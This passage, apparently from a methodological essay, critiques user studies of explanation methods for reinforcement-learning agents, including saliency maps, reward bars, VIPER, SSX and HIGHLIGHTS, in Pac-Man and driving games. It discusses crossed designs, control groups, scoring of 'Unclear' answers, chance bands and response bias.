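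Quizzes can help, but it also matters how a study treats people who fail them. Huber and colleagues let people continue only after they had answered every question correctly. If a study instead drops everyone who fails, and one display is harder to learn, the people left in that display's group will be more capable on average than those in the other groups. Researchers should therefore report how many people each group lost.

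The hardest difference to measure is how polished each method is. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, used pilot studies to choose settings for their new method, such as how many scenes to show. This is good practice, but the comparison favours the new method if researchers tune it on people and use an older one as they find it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a test with the same problem, in which each method comes with instructions, examples and tools. They note that the score depends on both the method and its packaging, so inventors could raise it by writing better instructions. They plan to publish all the packages and let inventors submit their own. They also suggest testing one method in a rich and a minimal package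 to show how much of the score comes from presentation.

### Crossing the choice of states with local detail

The best remedy for differences in state selection is a *crossed design*, in which researchers vary the choice of states and the local detail independently. With two ways to choose states, and local detail either present or absent, this takes four groups:

| | No local detail | Local detail |
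|---|---|---|
| Random states | R | R+D |
| Selected states | S | S+D |

Comparing S with R gives the benefit of better selection, and comparing R+D with R gives the benefit of local detail for the same states. If Y is a group's average score, the overall effect of the detail is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{R+D} - Y_R) + (Y_{S+D} - Y_S)\big]$$

The design can also reveal an *interaction*, which means that local detail helps more with one set of states than with the other:

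$$(Y_{S+D} - Y_S) - (Y_{R+D} - Y_R)$$

A saliency map might be useful only when something important is happening. To estimate this interaction between the map and the situation as precisely as the map's overall effect, a study needs about four times as many people, assuming equal groups and similar variation in each.

Huber and colleagues used this design with 133 people, recruited online, and three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent had the game's standard rewards, another earned rewards only for power pills, and the third had the standard rewards plus a penalty of 100 for being caught by a ghost. The researchers recorded 10,000 steps of each agent's play and made films of five clips. Two groups saw clips of random moments, which mostly showed common situations, and the other two saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. One group of each pair also saw saliency maps, which trace the network's output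 back through its layers to the pixels that contributed to it. Because a single random film could be unusually good or bad by chance, the researchers made ten random films and assigned them at random.

In the first task, participants chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in their own words. They earned a point for objects connected with the agent's goal or its main source of information, and lost up to one point for irrelevant ones. In the second task, they saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf. They received a bonus for choosing the one that scored more in the game.

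| Films | Saliency maps | Object score, all three agents | Correct choice of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Better selection clearly helped people identify important objects. Huber and colleagues measure the effect with a *rank-biserial correlation*. This is the chance that a random person who saw the selected moments scores higher than a random person from the other group, minus the chance of scoring lower. It was 0.34 without maps (p = 0.008) and 0.58 with them (p = 0.00003). If there were no ties, 0.58 would mean that the person who saw the selected moments scored higher 79% of the time.

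The results for choosing an agent were weaker. Selection helped significantly without maps (0.30, p = 0.014) but not with them (0.13, p = 0.18).

The saliency maps did not significantly improve either score. They may have helped a little when participants chose an agent after seeing random moments (0.21, p = 0.062). They may also have improved the written descriptions of strategies for people who saw selected moments, from 1.50 to 2.13 points (p = 0.088), but neither result was significant. When participants picked objects after seeing random moments, the group with maps did worse, scoring 0.73 points against 1.50. The researchers tested only whether maps helped, so another study is needed to confirm this apparent harm.

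The object scores show how misleading a study with only two of these groups could have been. One researcher might compare the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV film, as the global explanation, with random moments plus maps, as the local one. Global would win by 2.50 to 0.73. Another researcher might use the film of random moments as the global explanation and the selected moments plus maps as the local one. Local would then win by 2.55 to 1.50. The scores in both studies would be real, but the differences would mostly reflect which group saw the better clips.

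Even so, the result is about particular maps and doesn't show that local explanations in general are useless. Fewer than a third of participants' justifications in the first task mentioned the maps, and technical checks had found that the maps hardly changed with the action they were supposed to explain. The maps did seem to help people notice that the agents paid attention mainly to the area around Pac-Man. But the selected clips were more useful for finding the agents' goals, which put the maps at a serious disadvantage in a test of goals.

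### When the explanation reads the reward

Septon and colleagues kept the four groups but replaced the saliency maps with reward-decomposition bars, which they expected people to find easier to interpret. They recruited 164 people for each of two environments, a driving environment called Highway and Pac-Man. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast, which left 127 for Highway and 159 for Pac-Man.

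The four Highway agents earned different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and being in the right-hand lane:

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

One Pac-Man agent preferred normal pills, another power pills and the third blue ghosts. For each agent, participants saw eight moments in Highway or five in Pac-Man. They then compared the agent's priorities two at a time, saying, for example, whether it ranked normal pills above, below or equal to power pills. Random guesses would be right a third of the time.

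| Comparison | Highway | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Bars against no bars, random moments | Bars better (p = 0.014) | Bars better (p < 0.001) |
| Bars against no bars, HIGHLIGHTS moments | Bars better (p = 0.018) | Bars better (p < 0.001) |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random moments, no bars | No significant difference | HIGHLIGHTS better (p = 0.002) |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random moments, with bars | No significant difference | No significant difference |

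Septon and colleagues don't give standardised effect sizes, but readers can roughly judge the differences from the success rates for two difficult agents. The Fast and Furious agent was difficult because its rewards for speeding up and changing lanes were fairly close. The Pac-Man agent that preferred blue ghosts was also difficult, because the expected rewards from ghosts and normal pills were close.

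| What participants saw | Fast and Furious | Blue-ghost agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

The bars made more difference than the choice of moments for the driving agent, but less for the Pac-Man agent. For the blue-ghost agent, all four groups scored below the one-third expected from random guessing. HIGHLIGHTS may have reduced people's mistakes about this agent, but it would be an overstatement to say they understood it.

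Local explanations did better than global ones overall, the opposite of what the saliency-map study seemed to show. This may be because the question was about reward components, which the bars showed directly. Someone asked whether Pac-Man cares more about normal pills or power pills could compare the two bars, while someone with a film had to infer the preference from what Pac-Man did. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition "may have been too suited" to their task.

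The heights of the bars gave the groups who saw them an advantage. The labels weren't an unfair advantage, because the questions named the same components for everyone. In Pac-Man, the researchers had worked out the agents' true preferences by watching both their actions and their Q-values over several full games. Unlike the groups with films, the groups with bars therefore saw some of the same kind of evidence the researchers had used to write the answer key.

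There is a good argument for counting this as a success for the bars, because developers who want to know an agent's priorities would benefit from a display that shows them faithfully. But the study can't show whether people understood the agent or only read a chart. Researchers could test this by giving another group the bars without any picture of the game. If that group did just as well, the score would mostly reflect chart-reading. Asking questions about new situations would also help.

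Two findings from other studies suggest that reward bars can do more than supply the answer. Amitai and colleagues combined them with short films showing a highway agent's chosen action next to its second-best one. In both of their user studies, people ranked the agent's preferences better with the combination than with either display alone, so the bars can't have given them the whole answer. In Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent greatly overestimated the danger of harming its own allies, even though no question asked about this fault and no bar was labelled with it.

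The crossed design in the study by Septon and colleagues also has a flaw. The groups without bars watched short videos, with ten states of play before and after each moment. The groups with bars saw only a still image of the moment, because bars belong to a single state and take time to read. Adding the bars therefore also removed the motion and context. This probably worked against the bars, so the change of medium is unlikely to explain their advantage, but we can't tell from the study how large that advantage would have been with the same medium for everyone. A cleaner design would show everyone still images, or show everyone the video and pause it at the chosen moment, with bars for half of the groups.

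Testing in only one environment can also be misleading. HIGHLIGHTS helped in Pac-Man but not in Highway, where the researchers suggest agents can't behave in very many different ways. If most moments on the road are equally revealing, selecting them with an algorithm has little advantage over choosing them at random. A researcher who had run only the Highway study might have concluded that selecting states is a waste of effort.

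### Length can hide a difference between methods

Explanations of the same policy can also differ in length. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared two types of decision tree for explaining policies in a 20-by-20-cell maze. In a *complete* explanation, every branch ends in an action, such as "up". In a *contrastive* explanation, some branches end in "same as Alice", where Alice is an imaginary player whose simple policy participants had memorised. Alice goes up in the lower half of the maze, goes down in the upper half, and stays put if something is in the way.

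Contrastive explanations can be shorter, because a single branch can cover all the states where the agent does what Alice would do. But the reader then has to remember what Alice would do in those states. A study that used whatever trees the two methods produced could not separate the benefit of a shorter tree from the effort of remembering Alice's policy.

Narayanan and colleagues therefore generated policies at random and searched for ones that covered all four combinations of small and large trees for the two types of explanation. Small trees had three levels of tests and four or five endings, and large ones had five levels and nine or ten endings. Every tree matched its policy in at least 99% of the sampled states, so neither type had an advantage in accuracy. Participants saw a position in the maze and predicted the agent's next move. Each person answered four questions with each type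 of explanation and never saw the same policy twice.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Perceived difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete easier |
| Small | Large | Complete faster (p = 0.004) | Complete easier |
| Large | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | No significant difference |
| Large | Large | Complete faster (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |

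In the last row, where both trees were large, people were slower with the contrastive one, which shows that the type of explanation matters. The third row is the case in which a developer would normally choose a contrastive explanation, because it makes the tree much shorter. People were about as fast with either explanation in that case, most likely because the shorter tree saved about as much time as thinking about Alice added. Researchers who studied only that case might have concluded that the type of explanation doesn't matter.

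People's accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and did not differ significantly between the two types in any of the four cases. The researchers relied mainly on response times because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. They also excluded 36 of their 87 recruits, who had failed practice questions twice, so the results apply to people who can already follow a decision tree. Even the large trees were small, and for a tree with hundreds of endings, a contrastive version might be the only one that people could use.

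The same problem arises when the methods' explanations have no common measure of length. The 769-node tree that VIPER produced for Pong would probably do badly against a film of five clips, but much of the difference would be due to length. Researchers can measure how long people take to go through each display in a pilot study, then cut or extend the displays until these times are similar. A fair comparison might also test each method at two or three lengths, because one may be better when people have a minute and another when they have an hour.

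Crossing also has limits here. It works for saliency maps and reward bars because they can accompany any state. A decision tree covers all states at once, so there is no set of states to vary, but the researcher could show all participants the same example states and give the tree to only some participants. SSX chooses its own states as part of the explanation, so making it use random ones would turn it into a different method.

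### The comparison groups

Even when two methods get the same chance, comparing them only with each other doesn't show whether either is any good. Both might be useless, or both might do well because the question is easy. Four kinds of comparison group can help rule out these possibilities.

| Group | What it sees | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The rules of the game and the question | People can guess the answer from common sense or the wording |
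| Behaviour-only | The agent acting at the same moments, with no explanation | Watching the agent is enough |
| Random states | The same display for randomly chosen moments | Any moments would have done |
| Plain description of the answer | A sentence that states the agent's goal | People fail because the question is confusing or they aren't paying attention |

Researchers often use "no explanation" to mean that people watch the agent without further help, but this is worth separating from a condition where people see only the question. If people who have never seen the agent correctly choose "eat the ghost" 60% of the time because it sounds like what Pac-Man would want, a method that scores 65% for that agent has added very little. Singh and colleagues had a control group of 33 people who watched their coffee-making agents. Its score measures what people can work out by watching, but not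 how well they would have done with the question alone.

A behaviour-only group must see the same moments as the group with the explanation. In the saliency-map study, the right control for maps on HIGHLIGHTS-DIV moments is the same film without maps, which scored almost the same for both tasks. If the researchers had used only the film of random moments as a control, they would have credited the maps with the effect of selecting the moments. An explanation should be compared with the best alternative that uses the same resources. *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, a post about research into how neural networks work, calls for methods to beat other approaches "in a fair fight". In a goal study, if one group can replay clips or query the agent, the other groups should be able to as well.

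Random moments are a stronger baseline than the opening moments of an agent's play. Huber and colleagues describe earlier experiments on HIGHLIGHTS that also showed people the first few moments. That baseline did worst, perhaps because an agent has little chance to show how good it is at the start of a game. Comparing HIGHLIGHTS only with opening moments would have made it look better than it is. Random selection is harder to rig, provided a study uses several random samples, as both crossed studies did.

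The plain description of the answer gives a practical upper bound on scores. If only 80% of people choose the correct goal after reading that an agent "earns points only for eating power pills", the other 20% probably misunderstood the options or weren't paying attention, and no explanation can be expected to do much better. Rachum and colleagues include a similar upper bound in their proposed repair test. The description serves only as this bound, because answer leakage would make it unfair to treat it as a competing explanation.

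With both ends of the scale known, a researcher can report how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{method}} - Y_{\text{behaviour-only}}}{Y_{\text{plain description}} - Y_{\text{behaviour-only}}}$$

If the behaviour-only group scores 50%, the method's group 65% and the group with the plain description 80%, the method achieved half of the possible improvement. In another study, 65% might be barely above what people score by watching the agents. The ratio becomes unstable when the behaviour-only and plain-description scores are close together, but a small gap is still useful to know about because it means that people can already work out the answer from the agents' behaviour.

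All these groups cost money, and small groups give imprecise results. If each group has 33 people and each person answers one question with two options, the difference between two groups has a 95% margin of error of up to about 24 percentage points, which is as large as the whole advantage from showing five states instead of one in the earlier example. Asking each person several questions reduces the margin, but not as much as getting the same number of answers from new people, because a person who gets one question right tends to get the others right too. A researcher who can't afford every control should probably keep the behaviour-only group and first run the others as a small pilot, to catch questions that people can answer without seeing the agent or can't answer even when they know its goal.

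## A worked case: strategic states against decision-tree rules

Luss and colleagues tested whether people could use an explanation to tell apart EAT and HUNT, the two miniature Pac-Man agents. Some explanations came from SSX, a local method that picks out states the policy passes through on its way to others. The rest came from VIPER, a global method that imitates the policy with a decision tree. People did better with SSX. In the abstract of the published version, presented at the AAAI conference in 2023, Luss and colleagues conclude that their approach "leads to better understanding of the policy".

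Given the details of the study, this result supports a much narrower conclusion than the general claim that local explanations are better than global ones.

### The questionnaire

Participants first read what each agent was trained to do. They then studied one worked example for each method, with the answer and some reasoning that could lead to it.

Participants then answered twenty questions, ten for each method. Each set of ten had five explanations of EAT and five of HUNT. The methods were labelled only "type A" and "type B". For each explanation, participants chose Hunt, Eat or Unclear. At the end, they rated both methods on a five-point scale for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and understandability.

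In SSX's rows of game boards, Pac-Man was green and the ghost was red, or yellow once Pac-Man could eat it. The instructions called the pink board at the end of each row the "target state". In one explanation of HUNT, one row ended with Pac-Man closing in on the ghost after eating the pill, and another ended with him backing away from the pill because the ghost was near it. For EAT, one row ended with Pac-Man eating food, and another with him avoiding the ghost and ignoring the pill.

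For VIPER, the researchers designed a new display, Viper-D, which showed five rules. Each rule had a line of text and three boards, which highlighted where Pac-Man, the ghost and the pill had to be for the rule to apply. Under one rule in the worked example, Pac-Man moved down if at least six pieces of food remained, there was no food to his left, and he, the ghost and the pill were all in their highlighted regions. The answer to this example was EAT. The suggested reasoning was that the rules seemed to move Pac-Man away from the ghost but not necessarily towards the pill.

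### The results

The researchers received 37 responses from people with quantitative or technical backgrounds, not all of them AI experts. They removed five because, on two occasions, several identical responses arrived within 30 seconds, probably from someone pressing submit repeatedly. That left 32 responses, or 320 answers for each method.

| | SSX | Viper-D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | More (p = 0.01) | Fewer |
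| "Unclear" answers | Under 5% | Over 25% |
| Ratings | Higher | Lower |

Luss and colleagues plot the accuracies as bars and give only the p-value in the text. It comes from a *paired t-test*, which suits a study where everyone uses both methods. Assuming the pairs are each person's two scores, the test takes the difference d between them and divides the average difference by its standard error:

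$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of people. Pairing removes the effect of some people being better at such puzzles than others, which is a strength of the design.

SSX's lead is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. With 32 people, a two-sided p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a t of about 2.74, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.25 to 1.75 times the measured gap. If the measured gap were 20 percentage points, the interval would be about 5 to 35 points.

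This kind of test also accounts only for chance in who took part. It shows that a new group of similar people would probably do better with SSX on the same 20 explanations, but the result might not hold for new ones. A few unusually confusing sets of rules among the ten could have lowered everyone's Viper-D score.

The ratings also favoured SSX, but participants gave them after using both displays, and seeing a clear display next to a confusing one may have exaggerated the difference. Because the ratings are only opinions, they add little to the evidence from the 20 questions.

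### Why VIPER was the opponent

It would have been natural to test SSX against another local method, but Luss and colleagues argue that none was comparable. They say some of the other local work trained agents to be interpretable from the start, which doesn't help explain an agent that has already been trained. The rest produced contrastive explanations, about why an agent took one action and not another, which they see as a complement to SSX. They therefore compared SSX with a global method and used SSX to convey an agent's general goal, although they had so far used it mainly to explain particular situations.

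The argument is not fully convincing, because SARFA had been available since 2019 and its heat maps explain single decisions of a trained agent. Each heat map covers only the next action, so SARFA would probably have been poor at revealing the agent's goal, but it would have allowed a comparison with a local method.

They preferred VIPER to the other global methods because its readers also have to study states, which seemed to them a similar amount of work. They added that VIPER's rules, unlike other global explanations, give some idea of what the agent does in a particular situation. They built Viper-D because they thought showing people only text rules would be unfair.

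Building a better display for a rival method is good practice, but the researchers still had reason to expect VIPER to struggle. In discussing the Four Rooms maze, they say that rules can be informative when the state consists of continuous measurements but may confuse people when it consists of separate cells. Miniature Pac-Man, the game on which the study tested VIPER, is also made of separate cells.

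The claim of similar effort is also doubtful. A Viper-D explanation had five lines of text and 15 boards. The instructions estimated 10 to 15 minutes for the whole survey, which allows at most 45 seconds per question even if reading the instructions took no time. The estimate was not a limit, but a volunteer who believed it would have had little time to combine five rules into a guess about a goal.

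### Real boards against rules and regions

The two displays also gave people different kinds of information. An SSX board shows a complete situation, with the positions of Pac-Man, the ghost, the pill and the food, and the reader can see what changes from one board to the next. A Viper-D board shows regions where these things could be. If the regions for Pac-Man, the ghost and the pill had ten cells each, one rule would cover up to 1,000 arrangements, and the reader would have to imagine some typical ones. Each rule gives only the next action, so the reader would also have to work out what happens after it.

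The word "target" also helped SSX readers with the question itself. SSX selects states that lie on many of the policy's likely paths. Calling such a state a "target" implies that the agent is trying to get there, and readers were being tested on what the agent was trying to do. Viper-D had nothing similar. "Target" is a reasonable description of what SSX is meant to find, so using it doesn't leak the answer as crudely as printing "HUNT" on the board would. But it could leak the answer in some positions, because SSX takes the agent's final goal as given when it is within range. A pink board that showed the ghost being eaten, for example, would come close to stating the answer.

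The rules may also have been inaccurate. If these five rules were the entire tree, they were probably a rough approximation of a Pac-Man policy, since VIPER needed 769 nodes to play Pong perfectly. If they were selected from a larger tree, participants saw only part of VIPER's global explanation. Either way, participants could have scored low because the explanation was cut down rather than because it was global. Reporting how often the rules agreed with the neural network in ordinary play would help settle this.

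Luss and colleagues conjecture that SSX did better because people find it more natural to group states by where the policy is heading than by which action it takes next. That could well be true, but the study changed the grouping and the display together. A third display could separate the two effects by showing, for each VIPER rule, a row of real boards that satisfy it, with the action written alongside. If people still did better with SSX, that would support the conjecture. If the gap closed, the advantage came mostly from seeing real boards.

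### What to do with "Unclear"

More than a quarter of the answers for Viper-D were "Unclear", against fewer than one in twenty for SSX. The paper does not state how these answers counted towards accuracy, and the choice can change the result considerably.

Suppose they counted as wrong. Someone who can't tell the agents apart and admits it then scores 0%, while someone equally lost who guesses scores 50% on average. The score therefore depends partly on willingness to guess. One remedy is to give half credit for each "Unclear" answer, which is what a random guess would earn. If U is the percentage of "Unclear" answers for a method, half credit adds U/2 to its accuracy, and the gap between the methods becomes

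$$\text{gap}_{\text{half}} = \text{gap}_{\text{wrong}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(U_{\text{Viper-D}} - U_{\text{SSX}})$$

The rates differ by more than 20 points, so half credit narrows the gap by more than 10 points. A measured gap of 10 points or less would disappear or reverse.

A made-up example shows how much the rule matters. Out of 100 answers for each method, SSX has 80 right, 15 wrong and 5 "Unclear", while Viper-D has 60 right, 15 wrong and 25 "Unclear".

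| Treatment of "Unclear" | SSX | Viper-D | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as wrong | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 |
| Earns half credit | 82.5% | 72.5% | 10.0 |
| Left out | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.2 |

If the published accuracies had left out the "Unclear" answers, half credit would instead widen the gap, from 4.2 points to 10 in this example. Counting "Unclear" answers as wrong is perhaps the most natural reading of "percentage accuracy", but without the scoring rule, readers can't be sure whether the published gap is too large or too small. The researchers would also have to rerun the t-test on the corrected scores, because the p-value of 0.01 was calculated from the uncorrected ones.

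Half credit isn't obviously right either. If people who chose "Unclear" had to answer, they might beat 50% because they had a hunch, or do worse because the rules had misled them. Some uses of explanations also call for a different scale. An operator who knows an explanation is unclear can ask for more information, while one who confidently misreads it may let a faulty robot keep running.

The difference in the "Unclear" rates doesn't depend on the scoring rule. More than 80 of the 320 Viper-D answers were "Unclear", compared with fewer than 16 for SSX. Luss and colleagues conclude only that people felt more able to get information out of SSX, whether or not they answered correctly.

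### The missing comparisons

The study had no control condition that showed people only the agent's behaviour. For SSX, this would be an ordinary sequence of boards from the agent's play, starting from the same position and with no pink background. Since SSX's explanations are made of game boards, people might do equally well with this plain sequence. In that case, the clustering, the path counts and the choice of strategic states would add nothing for this task, and SSX would have beaten Viper-D only because it let people see the agent play.

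HIGHLIGHTS, which shows clips of important moments, would have been a stronger global opponent for the same reason. Luss and colleagues left out methods of this kind partly because they require estimates of Q-values. Yet the paper's appendix makes such estimates for this very game, using

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(t)]$$

Here r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, t is the next state, and V(t) is its value. The formula averages over possible next states because the ghost moves at random. The calculation takes some work, but so does SSX, which needs a simulator of the policy and the game.

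Their other reason is that an important state isn't necessarily one the agent is trying to reach. For EAT, the states with the largest differences between actions had Pac-Man right next to food, and the researchers did not think these were positions one would guide him towards. That is a fair point about what the method selects, but a person may not need to see a destination to name the goal. A clip of Pac-Man standing beside some food and then eating it is decent evidence that he is EAT. The questionnaire could have tested whether such clips reveal the goal better or worse than strategic states.

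### Two policies and one small maze

With only two possible answers, participants can often answer correctly using a rule of thumb. HUNT needs the pill and EAT does not, so a participant could answer "Hunt" whenever Pac-Man goes for the pill or chases a yellow ghost, and "Eat" otherwise. The rule fails when HUNT backs away from a pill that the ghost is guarding, but it should work for many positions. It is also much easier to apply to a row of boards than to a set of regions.

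The training made this cue stronger than participants knew. According to the appendix, EAT received a negative reward for eating the pill. Participants knew from the instructions that EAT didn't have to eat the pill, but not that it was penalized for doing so. An agent with no reward for the pill might still eat it when it is in the way, while an agent with a penalty has a reason to go around it. Some of what SSX revealed may therefore have been this penalty, which was not part of either goal as participants understood it.

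More goals would make the rule of thumb less useful. An agent that only had to stay alive, for example, might also ignore the pill and avoid the ghost, so participants would have to notice whether it went out of its way for food. The study also had only one trained network for each goal, so participants may have been recognising a habit of that network.

The small maze probably helped SSX too. SSX's explanations covered positions within six or eight moves of the starting point, and on a 10 by 7 grid, that can take Pac-Man most of the way across. A local explanation can easily include the pill, the ghost or a lot of food. In a game that lasts thousands of steps, six or eight moves might include nothing that distinguishes one goal from another.

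### The smallest test of the wider claim

In the study, technically trained people who had to tell EAT from HUNT found SSX's rows of boards, with a marked target, easier to use than Viper-D's rules and regions. A developer choosing between these two displays for a similar game has good reason to pick SSX. But the study doesn't show that coverage caused the difference, because horizon, display and labelling also changed.

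To test whether local explanations are better than global ones at revealing goals, a researcher would have to change coverage and keep the rest the same. SSX makes this fairly easy, because it can produce one row of boards from each of several starting positions as well as several rows from a single one. Four conditions would be enough:

| | One starting position | Four starting positions |
|---|---|---|
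| Plain boards from the agent's play | Four rows from one position | One row from each position |
| SSX boards with the strategic state marked | Four rows from one position | One row from each position |

Every display would have the same number of boards and extend the same number of moves ahead. Comparing the columns would show the effect of coverage, and comparing the rows would show the benefit of SSX over watching the agent. The wider displays might do better because boards from one position resemble each other and so contain less information, but with the number of boards held equal, that would be a real advantage of coverage.

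The questionnaire could stay at 20 questions, five for each condition. With 32 people again, each column would have 320 answers, and the difference between columns would have a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. Detecting a smaller effect would take more people.

A few other changes would be easy to make. Adding two goals, such as surviving and losing quickly, would reduce the score from random guessing to 25%, and training several agents for each goal would stop people from relying on one agent's habits. Participants would have to choose a goal every time and then state their confidence, which would replace "Unclear" and still record their uncertainty. To give people a reason to work through a difficult display, the researcher could also pay for correct answers, as Septon and colleagues did with a bonus of 30 cents for each agent.

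The starting positions should be the same for every goal. If they came from each agent's own games, participants could guess EAT from a board with most of its food gone, without looking at the explanation. Towers and colleagues avoided this in their Ms. Pac-Man study by explaining the same 20 situations for each of four goals, which gave them 80 questions.

VIPER doesn't fit this design because a decision tree has no starting position to vary. It could be a fifth condition, using real boards that satisfy its rules, but comparing it with the other four would again confound coverage with horizon. The result would still apply only to one way of presenting boards in one game. A general claim about local and global explanations would need the same test with other displays, such as video, and in environments where an agent takes much longer to reach its goal.

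## Scoring the answers: four methods and four Ms. Pac-Man goals

The 2025 goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues avoids several weaknesses of the contest between SSX and Viper-D. It used the full Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man, with four goals, four methods and 100 participants, who had to choose a goal every time. It also recorded which wrong answers people gave, and these change the meaning of some of the scores.

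### The survey

The researchers trained one agent for each goal, for 10 million steps. "Energy pill" is another name for the power pill.

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for every time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for every time step alive |

A sensible player might pursue any of the first three goals. The researchers added the fourth to see whether people could also recognise irrational behaviour, which matters to anyone debugging an agent.

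Each question showed a game board and an explanation of one agent's behaviour there. The explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation (DSE), a chart and written summary of the agent's predicted rewards over the next 40 steps (TRD), a sentence naming the agent's next action, or a SARFA heat map. Participants chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. They answered four questions for each method, 16 in all, and never learned whether they were right.

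The participants were English speakers from North America and the UK, recruited online and paid £5. Experience with AI made no noticeable difference. The 39 people who had some were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the other 61.

The lead author's doctoral thesis, Towers (2025), *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, describes the same study in more detail. Each method was used to explain all four agents on each of 20 boards, which made 80 questions per method. Five people answered each question, giving 400 answers per method.

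This arrangement gives the study a solid baseline. Every board appears equally often with each goal, so the board itself gives no clue to the answer. Suppose someone ignores the explanations and picks goal g with probability q_g. Each goal is correct a quarter of the time, so the expected score is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Even someone who always answers "survive" would score 25%, so the researchers didn't need a separate group that saw the boards and the question without an explanation.

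### How far from 25% is far enough?

The table gives the number of correct answers for each goal, out of roughly 100, and the overall accuracy.

| Method | Eat dots | Eat pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE (video) | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 53.0% |
| TRD (reward forecast) | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 34.9% |
| Next-action sentence | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 28.7% |
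| SARFA (heat map) | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 22.5% |

A group of people who guess will rarely score exactly 25%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to measure this kind of variation for tests of language models, and the same formula works for people. If the answers are independent and each has a probability p of being right, the standard error of the average over n answers is

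$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p at 0.25 and 400 answers, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. Guessing would score within 1.96 standard errors of 25% in 95% of studies, which gives a *chance band* of roughly 21% to 29%. The next-action sentence and SARFA both fall inside this band, TRD is above it, and DSE is far above it.

Each goal has only about 100 answers, so the band for a single goal is much wider, from 16.5% to 33.5%. DSE is above this band for all four goals, and TRD and the next-action sentence are above it for one goal each. If everybody guessed, about one of the 16 scores in the table would fall outside the band by chance, so a single high score needs checking.

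### A forecast with a minus sign

TRD scored high only for "lose a life", where participants were right 50.5% of the time. For the other three goals combined, they were right 29.8% of the time, just within the range expected from guessing on 300 answers.

Towers and colleagues have a convincing explanation. "Lose a life" is the only goal with negative rewards, so anyone who noticed that the forecast was below zero could pick it without understanding anything else about the chart. The sign also helps with the other goals, because a positive forecast rules out "lose a life". A participant who looked only at the sign would always get "lose a life" right and would guess among three options the rest of the time, for an overall score of

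$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(1) + \tfrac{3}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 50\%$$

The actual score was 34.9%, so people did worse than they could have done from the sign alone.

When the true goal had positive rewards, participants chose "lose a life" in only 24 of 299 answers, so most of them did seem to use the sign. They seem to have learned little from the rest of the chart. In the other 275 answers they chose among the three positive goals, and 89 of these answers (32%) were correct, close to the 33% expected from random choice.

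Yet the charts for these goals should look quite different. The dot-eater gets a reward every two or three steps, the ghost-hunter every 20 to 30 steps, and the survivor at every step. Telling them apart requires knowing how the rewards work, and most participants apparently didn't. They mistook the survivor for a dot-eater 42 times and recognised it only 27 times. TRD might do much better with engineers, as the thesis suggests, but this survey can't confirm that.

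The minus sign also gives away the goal, but in a different way from a bar labelled "blue ghosts". It is an accurate part of the forecast, and a developer could learn something true about the agent from it. But it identifies the goal only because of how the researchers wrote the reward. They could have given the agent +1 for losing a life and nothing otherwise. The agent would still have learned to die quickly, because discounting makes later rewards worth less, but its forecast would have been positive like the others.

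### When people have a favourite answer

The next-action sentence also had one high score, 46.5% for "survive". To interpret it, we need the *confusion table*, which counts how often people gave each answer for each true goal.

| True goal | Chose eat dots | Chose pills and ghosts | Chose survive | Chose lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 25 | 12 | 41 | 24 |
| Eat pills and ghosts | 32 | 18 | 30 | 18 |
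| Survive | 24 | 12 | 46 | 18 |
| Lose a life | 30 | 17 | 27 | 26 |

Participants chose "survive" 46 times out of 100 when it was right, but also 98 times out of 300 (about 33%) when it was wrong. This is *response bias*, a preference for one answer whatever the evidence. If they had learned nothing from the sentences, they would still have picked "survive" about a third of the time and scored well above the 25% expected from random guessing on that goal. At most the difference, about 13 points, can be attributed to the explanation, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

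Response bias can't raise the overall score in a balanced study, because people lose on the other answers whatever they gain on their favourite. People chose "Eat pills and ghosts" least often for the next-action sentence, and it scored only 18.

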